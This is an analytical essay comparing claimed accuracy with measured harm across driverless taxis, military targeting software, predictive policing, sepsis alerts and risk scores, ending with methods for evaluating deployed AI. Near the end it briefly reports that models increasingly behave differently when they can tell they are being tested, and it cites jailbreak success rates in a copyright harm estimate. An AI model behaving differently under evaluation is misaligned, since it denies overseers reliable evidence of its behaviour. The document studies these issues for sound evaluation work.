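The cars drive only on city roads that the company has already mapped, as Quartz (2026) notes, and none of the five areas gets much snow, so the result can't be applied to a winter in Minneapolis. Time of day may bias the comparison against Waymo. In the IIHS data, 41 percent of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27 percent of those involving human drivers. If that is because Waymo's cars do more of their driving at night, when people crash more, the human rate is too low for a fair comparison. Official mileage figures don't separate day from night, so nobody can adjust for this.

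The result also can't be applied to other companies. The IIHS data include 41 police-reportable crashes of driverless cars run by Cruise, a General Motors company. Cruise stopped driverless service in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. It published no usable mileage data, so its crash rate is unknown. Waymo is the only company that publishes enough data to judge its safety, and a company with a bad record would have little reason to publish it.

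*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types at every company that reports, because mileage data are missing. Its findings are consistent with Waymo's large reductions in intersection and single-vehicle crashes, but the method can't show whether any company has a lower crash rate overall.

#### More traffic

Waymo's effect on the number of injury crashes depends on what share of its miles replace human driving. At Waymo's rates, 100 of its miles carry about the same injury risk as 18 human miles, so injury crashes rise if those 100 miles replace fewer than 18 that a person would have driven. The rest could be miles driven without passengers, or trips that passengers would have made by bus or not at all. Waymo argues that its service could raise the total number of crashes only if it increased overall traffic by more than 80 percent, but this is the wrong test because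 it doesn't measure how much human driving the service replaces. Probably well over 18 percent of robotaxi miles replace human driving, since many passengers would have taken another taxi, but crash reports don't record what people would have done otherwise.

#### Deaths

In the IIHS data, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about one per 45 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's 271.3 million miles would have included about six fatal crashes. If Waymo had halved the risk, the expected number would be three, but a driver with the human rate would also have three or fewer over that distance about 15 percent of the time. Waymo gives no separate figure for deaths, saying that it has not driven far enough for a statistically reliable one. The fall in serious injuries makes a fall in deaths likely, but direct evidence will require far more miles.

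### School buses

American drivers must stop when a school bus shows flashing red lights, because children may be crossing. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to stay stopped for them. No car hit anyone, so none of these incidents added to the injury figures.

Waymo explained the fault to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software already had features to keep cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After a car had stopped for a school bus, the new version sometimes classified the car as blocking the bus and drove on while the lights were still flashing. The sensors worked normally, so a pedestrian-detection score would not have revealed the fault.

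Human drivers make this mistake individually, but a faulty software release can introduce it across a whole fleet within weeks. Updates can also spread quickly, and Waymo had installed one in all 3,067 recalled vehicles by 17 November.

The violations continued. On 12 January 2026 an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus in Austin. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent a remote worker in Michigan a prompt asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The software had stopped correctly and the human intervention caused the violation, which is another reason not to treat interventions as a measure of safety.

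Five other vehicles, presumably with human drivers, passed the same bus. Before deciding on a recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often people do this, but the recall report doesn't give the figures. A fair comparison would need the number of violations per encounter with a stopped bus, for both Waymo's cars and human drivers.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether Waymo's fix for school-bus violations had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents came after Waymo said it had finished the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Austin's school district had documented 19 incidents, including one in which a car drove on while a student was crossing, and Atlanta's schools had recorded six. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March, according to St-Pierre's *La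 NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026). That is encouraging, although schools were closed for part of that time.

### Crash reporting rules in 2026

NHTSA has required named companies to report crashes since 2021, under an instruction called the Standing General Order. It applies to crashes on public roads if the automated system was running at any point in the 30 seconds before impact. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) sets out the rules as they stood in May:

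- Within five days, a company must report a crash that killed someone, sent someone to hospital, opened an airbag, struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user, or left a vehicle needing a tow.
- By the middle of the next month, it must report other driverless crashes with property damage if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, if no other vehicle was involved, or if its car did the striking.

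On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica. The company told NHTSA that day and filed the required report five days later. The child had minor injuries, and the agency opened an investigation.

The order stops companies from choosing which crashes to disclose, and without it neither Waymo's comparison nor the IIHS study would be of much use. But it still depends on honest reports. In 2024 NHTSA reached a settlement with Cruise because the company had not fully reported the crash in which its car dragged the pedestrian.

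The dollar threshold dates from June 2025. Before then, companies had to report almost any contact, so the IIHS researchers excluded most of the reports they read. The change makes the records easier to compare with police data, but it also leaves out many minor crashes in which another vehicle hit a stationary driverless car. NHTSA considers such reports less useful for finding defects.

The order doesn't require companies to report mileage, so its data can't be used to calculate a crash rate for any company that keeps its mileage private. It also covers only physical impacts, and in 2026 NHTSA declined to add near misses because of the extra work for companies. The order therefore doesn't cover a car that passes a school bus without touching anyone. The Austin cases came to light through the school district, whose buses carry cameras.

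NHTSA says the order is meant to give early warning of defects, not to compare crash rates. It plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation and will consider requiring companies to report their mileage and fleet size as part of that proposal, according to a legal summary on Mondaq. In July 2026 the agency said it would develop "behavioral competencies" for driverless cars and tests to measure them, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). Officials hope to finish those rules before President Trump's term ends. A required test with a stopped school bus might have caught the August 2025 fault before the software reached the road.

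## What the cases share and where they differ

The table compares what makers, users or testers claimed for each system with later measurements. The last column rates only the evidence on whether the system reduced harm, so a case can have a well-documented death toll and still rate as very weak.

| Case | Accuracy claimed | Harm measured | Comparison | Result | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
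| Guided bombs in Iraq | "The most precise air campaign in history" | Civilian deaths at 103 bombed sites | The coalition's own count | One strike in five killed civilians, against an official one in 157 | Weak: no measure of the alternatives |
| Drones in Afghanistan | More precise than other air power | Engagements that hurt civilians | Crewed aircraft in the same war | Drones about ten times as likely to hurt civilians | Fair: one year, and missions may have differed |
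| Target lists in Gaza | Lavender right about 90 percent of its names | Deaths by age and sex | None | Civilians about 60 to 85 percent of the dead | Very weak: rules changed along with the software |
| Minab school | Maven helps to target "more precisely, more accurately" | Deaths, matched by name | None | About 157 dead | Very weak: one strike, findings still secret |
| Crime maps | Algorithm caught 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as analysts | Reported crime, but not stops or searches | Ordinary maps or patrols, chosen by lot | No reliable difference | Weak: trials too small |
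| Chicago's list | Later version over three times as accurate as the pilot | Shootings and arrests over a year | Similar people left off the list | No measurable protection, and more arrests | Fair: few shootings to count |
| Sepsis alerts | AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for Epic's first model | Deaths, for a simpler Saudi alert only | Wards with silent alerts, in random order | 15 percent lower risk, but only after adjustment | Fair for the simple alert, none for Epic's |
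| Breast screening | 80.5 percent of cancers caught, against 73.8 | Cancers that appeared between screenings | Two radiologists without AI, by lot | 82 against 93, which could be chance | Good that AI does no worse, uncertain that it does better |
| Medical chatbots | Relevant condition named in 94.9 percent of cases | None, only choices in written scenarios | People's usual sources, by lot | No better | None on patients |
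| Driverless taxis | 82 percent fewer injury crashes | Injury crashes per mile | Estimated rate for human drivers nearby | 82 percent fewer, or nearer 70 with another human rate | Strong for injuries, weak for deaths |

Waymo's claim is about injury crashes, which are a harm. Most of the other claims are about things like where a bomb lands or how well a score sorts patients, and the buyer has to assume that less harm will follow.

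### Why accuracy and harm come apart

The formula for total harm combines the number of uses (N), the share with a wrong target (m) and the average harm when the target is wrong (a) or right (b). It leaves out the harm a system prevents. If e is the average harm that each correct use prevents, then:

net harm = N × (m × a + (1 − m) × (b − e))

A system reduces harm only if (1 − m) × (e − b) is larger than m × a. (In war, e would include whatever the enemy would otherwise have done, which is very hard to estimate.)

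So accuracy can't be used to rank systems by the harm they do. Only 12 percent of the patients flagged by Epic's first sepsis model had sepsis. Assuming correct alerts do no harm, the model still does more good than harm if each correct alert prevents more than about seven times the harm that a false one causes. That is plausible when a false alert leads to a nurse's visit and a blood test. Lavender was reportedly right about nine names in ten, but each wrong name could lead to the death of a man and everyone at home with him.

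Better guidance can put a bomb exactly on the wrong target. It does not change m and may raise a. Minab is the clearest case, and Khan describes the same failure with a single car. In February 2017 an air-support coordinator in Mosul was looking for a dark, heavily armoured car bomb and picked out a vehicle with covered windows. The air strike hit it directly. It was a family's unarmoured Opel station wagon, and seven civilians died.

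**More frequent use.** Software that makes targets easy to find raises the number of strikes (N), as the Gospel probably did in Gaza. Something similar could happen in civilian life. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) imagine an American state that replaces its minimum driving age with a prediction of each applicant's crash risk. The state licenses more teenagers, and those who pass assume they are safe drivers and take more risks, which wipes out the gain in safety.

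**Looser limits on permitted harm** raise b, however good the aim. Israeli officers described far higher limits in Gaza than American commanders usually allowed against Islamic State. Gopal told Airwars that the coalition bombed whole houses in eastern Mosul to kill one or two snipers, all after the rule change of December 2016. Commanders may also choose not to use precise weapons. In another Mosul strike in 2016, the official in charge saved the more precise weapons for later attacks, and a bomb aimed at one car hit three cars and killed three civilians.

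If nobody acts on a system's output, e falls to zero, though so does the harm from its mistakes. That is largely what happened in Plainfield. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) mentions a large pilot in which randomly chosen caseworkers were given a tool for matching jobseekers with employment programmes and largely ignored it.

Over-trust is the more dangerous mistake because it removes the check that was supposed to lower m. The best example is the officer who spent 20 seconds on each of Lavender's names, although Fortune (2024) said it could not verify the sources' accounts. At Minab, people made both mistakes in one strike when they trusted an old database entry and bypassed the alerts about its age. Requiring a human to approve each decision therefore guarantees little, because the result depends on which output that person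 believes.

**A correct prediction may not lead to effective action.** Chicago's list shows this best. Some economists argue that certain decisions need only a prediction. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella, for example, only needs to know whether it will rain, because umbrellas work and carrying one doesn't change the weather. Wang and colleagues found no real decision of this kind among the systems they studied. Sepsis comes fairly close, since antibiotics work, but a prediction helps only if doctors then give them to patients who would not otherwise have received them in time.

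In education, Liu and colleagues report that an advising programme built on student data raised graduation rates at Georgia State University by 7 percentage points in a six-year randomised trial. An observational study of Wisconsin's system for predicting which pupils will drop out found weak effects or none. One obvious difference among many is that the Georgia programme included advice.

**Conditions unlike the test.** A change of setting usually raises m. Epic's first sepsis model did much worse in Michigan than in the company's own tests. American courts use the Public Safety Assessment to help decide whom to hold before trial. Its developers built it from 1.5 million cases in 300 jurisdictions, but in some places violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in those data. The tool's risk thresholds are badly wrong there, and courts detain too many people.

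Using a system can change the conditions that make its predictions accurate. One model correctly predicted that asthma patients were unlikely to return to hospital, but their risk was low because hospitals had been sending them to intensive care. A hospital that used the prediction to give these patients less care would have removed the reason it was true.

**Failing to count harm** changes none of the terms directly, but it keeps all of them from improving. In a 2014 report on Pakistan, Lewis argued that a military that doesn't recognise civilian harm won't take the right steps to prevent it, according to Just Security's *New study may explode some myths about drones*. More than a month before publishing their survey, Khan and Gopal sent the coalition against Islamic State the names of the dead, photographs and witnesses' contact details for every allegation near a logged strike. The coalition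 answered their other questions but never responded to those allegations. The crime-map trial in Los Angeles left a similar gap, because nobody logged what officers did in the squares.

### Seven flaws in decisions based on prediction

Wang and colleagues, computer scientists at Princeton University and Microsoft Research, offer the best-developed general account. They define "predictive optimization" as using machine learning to predict future outcomes for individuals and making decisions about them based on those predictions. They collected 47 examples from 387 articles, reports and web pages, and studied eight in detail, including tools for bail, hiring, loans and child protection. They list seven flaws and found at least partial evidence of each one in all eight tools.

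| Flaw | Closest example among the cases here |
|---|---|
| Good predictions may not lead to good decisions | Chicago's 2013 pilot |
| The data measure a stand-in for the real goal | "Affiliation with Hamas" as a stand-in for being a fighter |
| The training data don't match the place of use | Epic's first sepsis model |
| Social outcomes are hard to predict | Over 80 percent of the 500 Chicagoans with the highest predicted risk were not shot |
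| Error rates differ between groups, and technical fixes can't remove the difference | Little evidence either way |
| People can't effectively contest a decision | Nobody on Lavender's list could appeal |
| People adapt to the measure (Goodhart's law) | Planners reworked strikes until the estimate of civilian deaths was low enough |

The fifth flaw is that an imperfect tool can't be equally accurate by every measure for two groups that offend at different rates. Suppose a tool catches half of all future offenders in two groups of 1,000 people, and half of its flags are right in each group. If 200 people in the first group will offend, the tool flags 100 of them and 100 of the 800 who won't, or 12.5 percent. If 100 people in the second group will offend, it flags 50 of them and 50 of the 900 who won't, or 5.6 percent. A flag is equally reliable in both groups, but an innocent person in the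 first is more than twice as likely to get one. Equalising that risk would make either the share of offenders caught or the reliability of flags unequal.

Chicago's list fits this account almost perfectly, but several other cases fall outside its definition. Wang and colleagues exclude PredPol because it makes decisions about places, although its forecasts led police to stop individuals in Los Angeles and their data had a similar weakness. On a strict reading, the definition also excludes Lavender, which estimated whether a man was already a militant, not what he would do later. Five or six of the seven flaws still seem to apply to Lavender, which suggests that the definition leaves out systems with many of the same problems.

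The account is weakest on medicine. Wang and colleagues cite Epic's first sepsis model as an example of the limits to prediction, but they also say that biological outcomes are more predictable than social ones. Epic's second version did much better in outside tests, so the first was probably just a poor model.

They conclude that such systems are illegitimate by default, and that developers should have to show otherwise. This seems right for police lists and bail, but too strong for a list used to offer people jobs. They partly accept this, since they ask for more justification when a system imposes burdens than when it hands out opportunities, which in the formula is the difference between a high and a low a. Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan also co-wrote the paper by Liu and colleagues, which is more open to the possibility that these systems work. It cites sepsis systems that led to more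 treatment or, in a before-and-after comparison, to fewer deaths, and it recommends evaluating every predictive system as a change of policy.

### Three failures of benchmarks

Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, start from tests of generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, code or images. They collected 28 cases in which a system did well on a benchmark but disappointed in use, and they found three recurring failures:

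- Proxy displacement, in which an easy measure replaces the real goal. About 40 percent of the programs that one coding assistant wrote contained a known type of security weakness, which a test of whether code runs correctly would miss.
- Temporal collapse, in which testers mistake short-term results for lasting ones. Students finish more work with a chatbot, but may not be able to do it alone later.
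- Distributional concealment, in which an average hides the people who do badly.

One health-care algorithm combined the first and third failures. It used patients' costs as a proxy for how ill they were. Black patients had 26.3 percent more chronic illnesses than white patients with the same score, because they had been getting less care for the same needs.

Proxy displacement fits nearly every case in the table. A bomb's landing error, Lavender's 90 percent and a collateral damage estimate all served as proxies for civilian deaths, but nobody checked them against actual deaths. Breast screening is an exception, because researchers chose a proxy, cancers diagnosed between screenings, that doctors already had reason to trust.

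The cases also fit the claim that averages can conceal important differences. Striking one wrong target, such as the Minab school, barely changes an average over a thousand strikes, and Waymo's average hides a much smaller reduction in front-to-rear crashes. The formula for total harm has the same weakness because it adds up deaths without showing who died.

Temporal collapse is harder to find in these cases. In most of them the harm was immediate, and a proper count on the day would have found nearly everything that longer observation could. But the gains in two Shreveport districts faded as officers' hours fell, and doctors won't know for years whether the extra cancers in the Swedish trial were dangerous.

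Mondal and Bhardwaj chose only failures, so their cases can't show how often good benchmark scores mislead. Several of the cases, including Epic's sepsis model and an automated essay marker, are not generative AI. Their list matching cases to the three failures leaves out eight of the 28, including the Epic model, false alarms that wear out intensive-care staff, and doctors who trust a machine too much. So the three failures describe bad tests better than people's responses to a system, which did much of the damage in Gaza and Minab.

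Mondal and Bhardwaj propose measuring "utility", the change in a person's ability to reach their goals through interaction with the system. This suits students and programmers. In war it could give a perverse result, because software that supplies targets helps an officer who wants more of them reach that goal. Mondal and Bhardwaj also ask evaluators to list everyone a system affects, but utility would not count harm to a family living next door to a target, because they never interact with the software.

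### Why some fields can measure harm

Waymo publishes its mileage, and a hospital trial records every patient. But the number of strikes that used Maven in Somalia is secret, and the coalition's strike log in Iraq was unreliable, so nobody can work out a rate of harm per strike in either case.

The cases also differ in how long it takes to measure harm. A crash injures people at once, and most sepsis deaths come within weeks, but breast cancer deaths can take many years. Violence is rare in any one place, so even a good police trial may end before enough has occurred to detect an effect.

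The alternative to using the machine is also clearer in some fields than in others. Without a robotaxi, most passengers would have travelled in a car with a human driver. Liu and colleagues point out that an organisation without a predictive model would usually fall back on fixed rules or its staff's judgement. Without a drone, a commander might have sent a jet, sent troops or left the target alone, and the drone's estimated effect on harm depends on which of these it is compared with.

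The cases also differ in whether outsiders can get information about the harm. American regulators require companies to report driverless crashes. In July 2026 American lawmakers demanded the Pentagon's findings on Minab (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), so far without success. Khan found no finding of wrongdoing in the coalition's files and fewer than a dozen condolence payments. Gopal said "there are no consequences for getting it wrong," and so no incentive to get it right.

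These differences don't exactly follow the boundaries between fields. In medicine, hundreds of hospitals used Epic's first model although nobody had measured whether it saved lives, and nobody counts the patients whom chatbots mislead. The lack of good evidence from war doesn't prove that targeting software makes things worse.

Driving has another advantage besides record-keeping. A driverless car does the whole job itself, and nobody gets hurt when it works properly. A targeting system passes its output to people, who then kill someone even when everything goes as planned. Better performance is therefore much more likely to reduce harm in driving than in targeting.

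### Policy and intent in the military cases

A defender of precision weapons could object that the military cases provide little evidence about machines. Israeli officers chose how many bystanders a strike could kill, commanders in Raqqa chose to encircle the city, and the Saudi-led coalition in Yemen may have hit civilian sites on purpose. A different government with the same equipment might have done far less harm.

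Lewis found that drone strikes in Pakistan were more likely to hurt civilians than those by military forces in Afghanistan. Just Security attributes the Pakistan strikes to the CIA and says the pattern may have reversed in 2013. That year, civilian deaths from drones fell almost to zero in Pakistan and reportedly rose by 300 percent in Afghanistan. The aircraft are unlikely to have caused such large changes in a single year.

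But if this objection is right and harm depends on who uses a weapon and under what rules, then a military can't cite the weapon's accuracy as proof that it protects civilians. Lewis similarly wrote that "platform characteristics alone are not the driver" of lower civilian casualties.

Policy also depends partly on the machine. Israel could hardly have carried out a policy of bombing junior militants at home without a list like Lavender's. Civilian systems also tend to be introduced alongside new policies. New Jersey brought in algorithmic risk scores for defendants in 2017, and the number of people it held before trial later fell by 67 percent. Liu and colleagues warn that it is hard to separate the effect of such tools from wider reforms made at the same time, but that doesn't mean the tools have no effect.

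The objection rules out some popular arguments against AI, such as the claim that the death toll in Gaza shows target-selection software is deadlier than human analysts. A fair test would compare two systems under the same rules. The closest example is Lewis's comparison of drones and crewed aircraft in Afghanistan, in which the drones did worse, partly because of a lack of training.

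## How to test whether a deployed system reduces harm

Lewis could compare drones with crewed aircraft because both flew in the same war. Most systems have no alternative in use alongside them, so someone has to set up the comparison, which takes more planning than an accuracy test.

### What a test of COMPAS could not show

COMPAS is a commercial program that scores how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica checked the program's scores against what defendants later did. Liu and colleagues recount that ProPublica's figure for overall accuracy was close to the developer Northpointe's own. The program was also wrong about Black and white defendants at similar rates. But when it was wrong about Black defendants, it tended to score them too high, which could lead a judge to treat them more harshly.

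Both checks measured how often the score was right. Neither covered what judges did with it, and a score affects a defendant only through the judge's decision. A biased score does no damage if judges ignore it, and it could even help if it replaces a judge's more biased guess. But if judges defer to it, the same bias could keep people in jail who would otherwise have gone home.

The records used for such checks usually show arrests, which are an imperfect measure of crime because they depend partly on where the police patrol. They also don't show how people in jail would have behaved if released. Suppose a program labels 100 defendants high-risk, and judges jail 60 and release the 40 who seem most reassuring in court. If police later arrest 10 of those 40, the recorded arrest rate is 25 percent, but the rate would probably have been higher if all 100 had been released.

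Liu and colleagues therefore start from the decision instead of the prediction. Each defendant has two possible futures, one in which the judge sees the score and one in which the judge doesn't. The effect of the system is the difference between them:

effect = average outcome with the system − average outcome without it

Researchers can observe what happens to a person with the system or without it, but not both at the same time, so no set of past records, however large, can show the system's effect on any single person. They can estimate the average effect by finding or creating a similar group that went without the system and comparing outcomes.

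### Four ways to make the comparison

| Design | What it needs | When it fails | What it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | Control over who gets the system, and enough harmful events to count | Too few events, or effects that spread to the comparison group | Hospital alerts, advice tools, risk scores |
| Staged rollout | Several sites and control over their starting dates | Something else changes at the same time | Systems that will go everywhere anyway |
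| Cutoff comparison | A fixed threshold that triggers an action, and saved scores on both sides of it | Staff override the threshold or adjust the scores | Benefits, loans, automatic alerts |
| Matched rates per use | Full counts of uses and harms for the system and its alternative | The two do different kinds of work, or people count their harms differently | Driverless cars, weapons, software agents |

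#### Randomised trials

Dane County, Wisconsin, ran a randomized trial of the Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial risk score. For 30 months from 2017 to 2019, a computer calculated the score for every case, but judges saw it only in randomly selected cases. Researchers then followed the defendants for two years. Seeing the score made a negligible difference to judges' decisions overall, and there were few notable differences in what defendants did afterward. Judges were somewhat more lenient with women when they saw the score.

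A more accurate score would probably have changed little in Dane County, because the judges were hardly using the one they had. The trial may have understated the scores' effect, though, because the same judges handled cases with and without scores. They could have learned which defendants tend to score high and applied that knowledge to every case. Randomly assigning judges, rather than cases, to receive scores would avoid this problem. But one county has few judges, and a trial with few independent units can easily miss a real effect, as Philadelphia's police trial probably would have.

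Results can also change with scale. Liu and colleagues describe a digital health programme that worked in a pilot but failed in a larger trial. The organisation running it had limited staff, so each additional patient slowed the help for everyone else. Trials can also overstate a system's benefit, since doctors who know that researchers are watching may pay more attention to an alert than usual.

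#### Staged rollouts

A staged rollout, such as the Saudi sepsis trial, uses the sites still waiting for a system as the comparison. The basic calculation subtracts any change that was happening everywhere:

effect = (change at sites with the system) − (change at sites still waiting)

If deaths fall from 4.0 to 3.5 per 100 patients in hospitals with a new alert, and from 4.0 to 3.8 in hospitals still waiting for it, the estimated effect of the alert is 0.3 fewer deaths per 100 patients, not 0.5.

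Kentucky made two changes to its pretrial rules at once, which makes their effects hard to separate. In June 2011 the state told judges to give more weight to risk scores, and to release low- and moderate-risk defendants without a cash bond unless they gave a reason for doing otherwise. Albright's 2019 study of the court records found that judges became more lenient overall, but that white defendants benefited more than Black defendants. Their gains were 30 percent larger at low risk and 62 percent larger at moderate risk. Part of the gap remained after Albright allowed for differences between judges.

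A test of the score's accuracy could not have found this gap, because it arose from how judges used the scores. But the rule took effect across Kentucky on the same date, so there were no courts in the state without it to compare against. Introducing the rule a few counties at a time would have cost little and given much stronger evidence of its effect.

#### Cutoff comparisons

Some organisations act whenever a score passes a fixed cutoff. Researchers can then use regression discontinuity, which compares people just above the cutoff with people just below it. The Cornell study of drone strikes used this method with a date as the cutoff.

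American unemployment offices have used a model that scores claimants from 1 to 20 on how long they are likely to stay out of work. High scorers must attend training and job services. When an office has places for only some of the people at the borderline score and picks among them at random, it creates a small randomised trial. Researchers have used ties like these to evaluate the programme.

In a 2003 study, Black and colleagues found that the predicted length of unemployment was generally unrelated to how much the services helped. Their model predicted unemployment better than earlier models in other states, but it could not direct places to the people who would benefit most because it did not predict benefit. An office might still choose to help the people in greatest need first, but it should defend that choice as fair, not efficient.

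A cutoff comparison fails if staff can move people across the line. Liu and colleagues cite research on child welfare in which caseworkers altered the inputs to get the score they wanted. The comparison also measures the effect only on borderline cases, so a hospital that studied patients near its alert threshold would learn little about the sickest patients. It is impossible if an organisation deletes the scores of people below the line.

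#### Matched rates per use

When nobody can control who uses a system, researchers can still compare its harm per use with that of the alternative, matching uses of the same kind. Waymo's comparison with human drivers works this way. Matching matters because organisations often give a new system the easier work. In this invented example, an AI agent (software that carries out tasks by itself) and human staff each handle 1,000 jobs.

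| Who does the work | Harms in easy jobs | Harms in hard jobs | Harms overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agent | 9 in 900 (1%) | 10 in 100 (10%) | 19 in 1,000 (1.9%) |
| Human staff | 4 in 500 (0.8%) | 40 in 500 (8%) | 44 in 1,000 (4.4%) |

The agent's overall rate of 1.9 percent is less than half the staff's, yet the agent is worse at both kinds of job. The right comparison is with the rate the staff would have had on the agent's mix of work, which is about 1.5 percent.

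Researchers can only match jobs on recorded factors. If staff keep the most delicate jobs for themselves, but those jobs are recorded as "hard" along with the agent's, the comparison will make the agent look safer than it is. Researchers also need to define a use the same way and count harm equally thoroughly on both sides. The claim that drones killed 35 times as many civilians as crewed aircraft met neither condition.

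### From a benchmark failure rate to expected harm

All four designs need a system that is already in use, or nearly so. Before that, a developer often has only benchmark results, and turning them into an estimate of harm takes several more numbers:

expected harm = uses × share of uses in which the risky situation arises × failure rate in that situation × share of failures that somebody acts on × damage each time

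Most safety benchmarks measure mainly how often a system fails. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79 percent relied mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 graded harm by severity, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for their scale.

They show how much the missing numbers matter with an older model, Claude 3 Haiku. On one benchmark it refused 81 percent of harmful requests for sexual content and 85 percent of those about violence or extremism, which looks like nearly the same level of safety. But in a collection of about a million real chatbot queries, requests for sexual content were more than seven times as common. Multiplying the two gives an expected failure about once in 87 queries for sexual content and once in 830 for violence. (This says nothing about which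 does more damage, and one answer that helps a violent extremist could outweigh a great many explicit stories.)

#### A worked example

In one case, Yu and colleagues estimate how much money copyright failures might cost a platform with 1,000 daily users who each send ten queries. They take the failure rate from a test of GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, with jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get a model past its safety rules. The table shows how they multiply their estimates step by step.

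| Step | Estimate | Result per year |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 10,000 a day | 3.65 million queries |
| Share that use a known jailbreak pattern | 1% | 36,500 attempts |
| Share of attempts that succeed on the benchmark | 0.6% | 219 failures |
| Share of infringements that lead to a lawsuit | 0.2% | 0.44 lawsuits |
| Typical damages | $31,591 | about $14,000 |

With each step rounded to a power of ten, the estimate is roughly $10,000 a year. A failure rate of 0.6 percent implies a lawsuit about every two years even on a small platform. With a million daily users, the same arithmetic gives about $14 million.

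The estimate depends on several uncertain numbers. Nobody knows what share of jailbreaks concern copyright, so it includes all of them, which pushes the total up. It also leaves out people who simply ask for a paywalled article, which pushes the total down. The share of infringing answers assumed to reach court, 0.2 percent, is about 4,000 federal copyright cases a year divided by about two million takedown notices. Most infringing answers probably never lead to a notice, so the true share could be much smaller. Damages in past cases varied so widely that using the low or high end of the usual range would change the annual total to about $150 or $1.3 million.

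The calculation also measures the platform's loss, not the authors'. The about 218 failures that nobody sues over still cost the platform nothing, although some may cost a writer a sale. Estimating harm to the public requires replacing the last two rows with the share of failures that hurt someone and the severity of the harm.

Dobbe, who studies the safety of whole systems, objects that this kind of arithmetic may be wrong for AI, because failures often come from interactions between people and software that no single rate describes. Yu and colleagues reply that the same is true of nuclear power and aviation, where engineers use such estimates to compare orders of magnitude and then add safety margins. That seems the right use for them. An estimate that could be wrong by a factor of ten can separate a risk of $14,000 from one of $14 million, but it can't show that a system with an estimate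 of 1.9 is safer than one with 2.1.

How often a system is used can matter more than its benchmark results. Yu and colleagues tested chatbots on scenarios about American teenagers in distress. In the scenarios about suicide attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each fell below the standard for a good reply 12.5 percent of the time. But the researchers estimated about 14 times as much potential harm from GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because they assumed that ChatGPT had 59 percent of teenage users and Claude 3 percent. They stress that these estimates describe exposure, not injuries.

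### Ruling out rare harms

Some harms are so rare that a test may contain none, and developers may then be tempted to report a rate of zero. A short calculation shows what a clean record can establish. If the chance of harm in each use is p, the chance of n harmless uses in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95 percent confidence, the highest rate still compatible with a clean record is the one that would produce such a record only 5 percent of the time:

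(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

A system that passes a benchmark of 1,000 prompts with no failures could still have a failure rate as high as 0.3 percent. At that rate, a chatbot that receives a million such prompts a day would fail 3,000 times a day. Ruling out a rate of one harm in 10,000 uses takes about 30,000 uses without harm, or about 47,000 if one harm occurs. Human drivers average about one fatal crash per 45 million miles, so a driverless fleet would need about 135 million miles without one to show that its rate is lower.

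The rule of three assumes that uses are independent, which is often false for software. Suppose a company runs an agent 100 times on each of 300 tasks and sees no harm in 30,000 runs. If the same tasks tend to go wrong every time, the runs amount to something closer to 300 independent cases than 30,000, and the upper limit on the harm rate is closer to one in 100 than one in 10,000. Uses by thousands of different customers are not independent either if every copy of the model shares a flaw.

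The 3/n limit also assumes that somebody would have noticed any harm. If people detect only a tenth of harms, the limit rises to 30/n, and 30,000 apparently clean uses rule out only rates above one in 1,000. The air coalition's nearly clean record in Iraq had this weakness.

Testers can study rare situations faster by creating them deliberately, for instance by simulating thousands of stops behind a school bus. They then have to multiply the failure rate by how often the situation arises on real roads. Counting near misses also helps, because they are more common than injuries, but only if fewer near misses mean fewer injuries.

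### Language models and agents in 2026

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that a model's results in tests before release don't reliably predict how useful or risky it will be in practice. According to the report, developers may have trained the model on the test questions, a multiple-choice format may allow shortcuts, and models increasingly behave differently when they can tell that they are being tested. This last problem also undermines the 3/n rule, because clean test runs may not represent real use.

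Models with similar benchmark scores can make errors at different rates. In one study, researchers retrained language models to sound warm and empathetic. The new versions were 10 to 30 percentage points more likely than the originals to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores were similar.

Agents make the gap between benchmark scores and harm more serious because they remove a step at which a person might stop a mistake. Suppose a model gets 1 percent of refund decisions wrong, and a clerk who reviews them misses one error in 20. Wrong decisions then reach customers in 0.05 percent of cases. If the company lets the agent issue refunds directly, this rises to 1 percent, which is 20 times the harm with the same benchmark score.

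#### FRAME

The Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME), based at Virginia State University, is trying to collect the missing evidence at scale. In *Real-World AI Evaluation*, Schwartz and Waters (2026), who help lead the forum, compare today's benchmarks to clinical trials and call for something more like epidemiology, which tracks what happens once a treatment is in general use.

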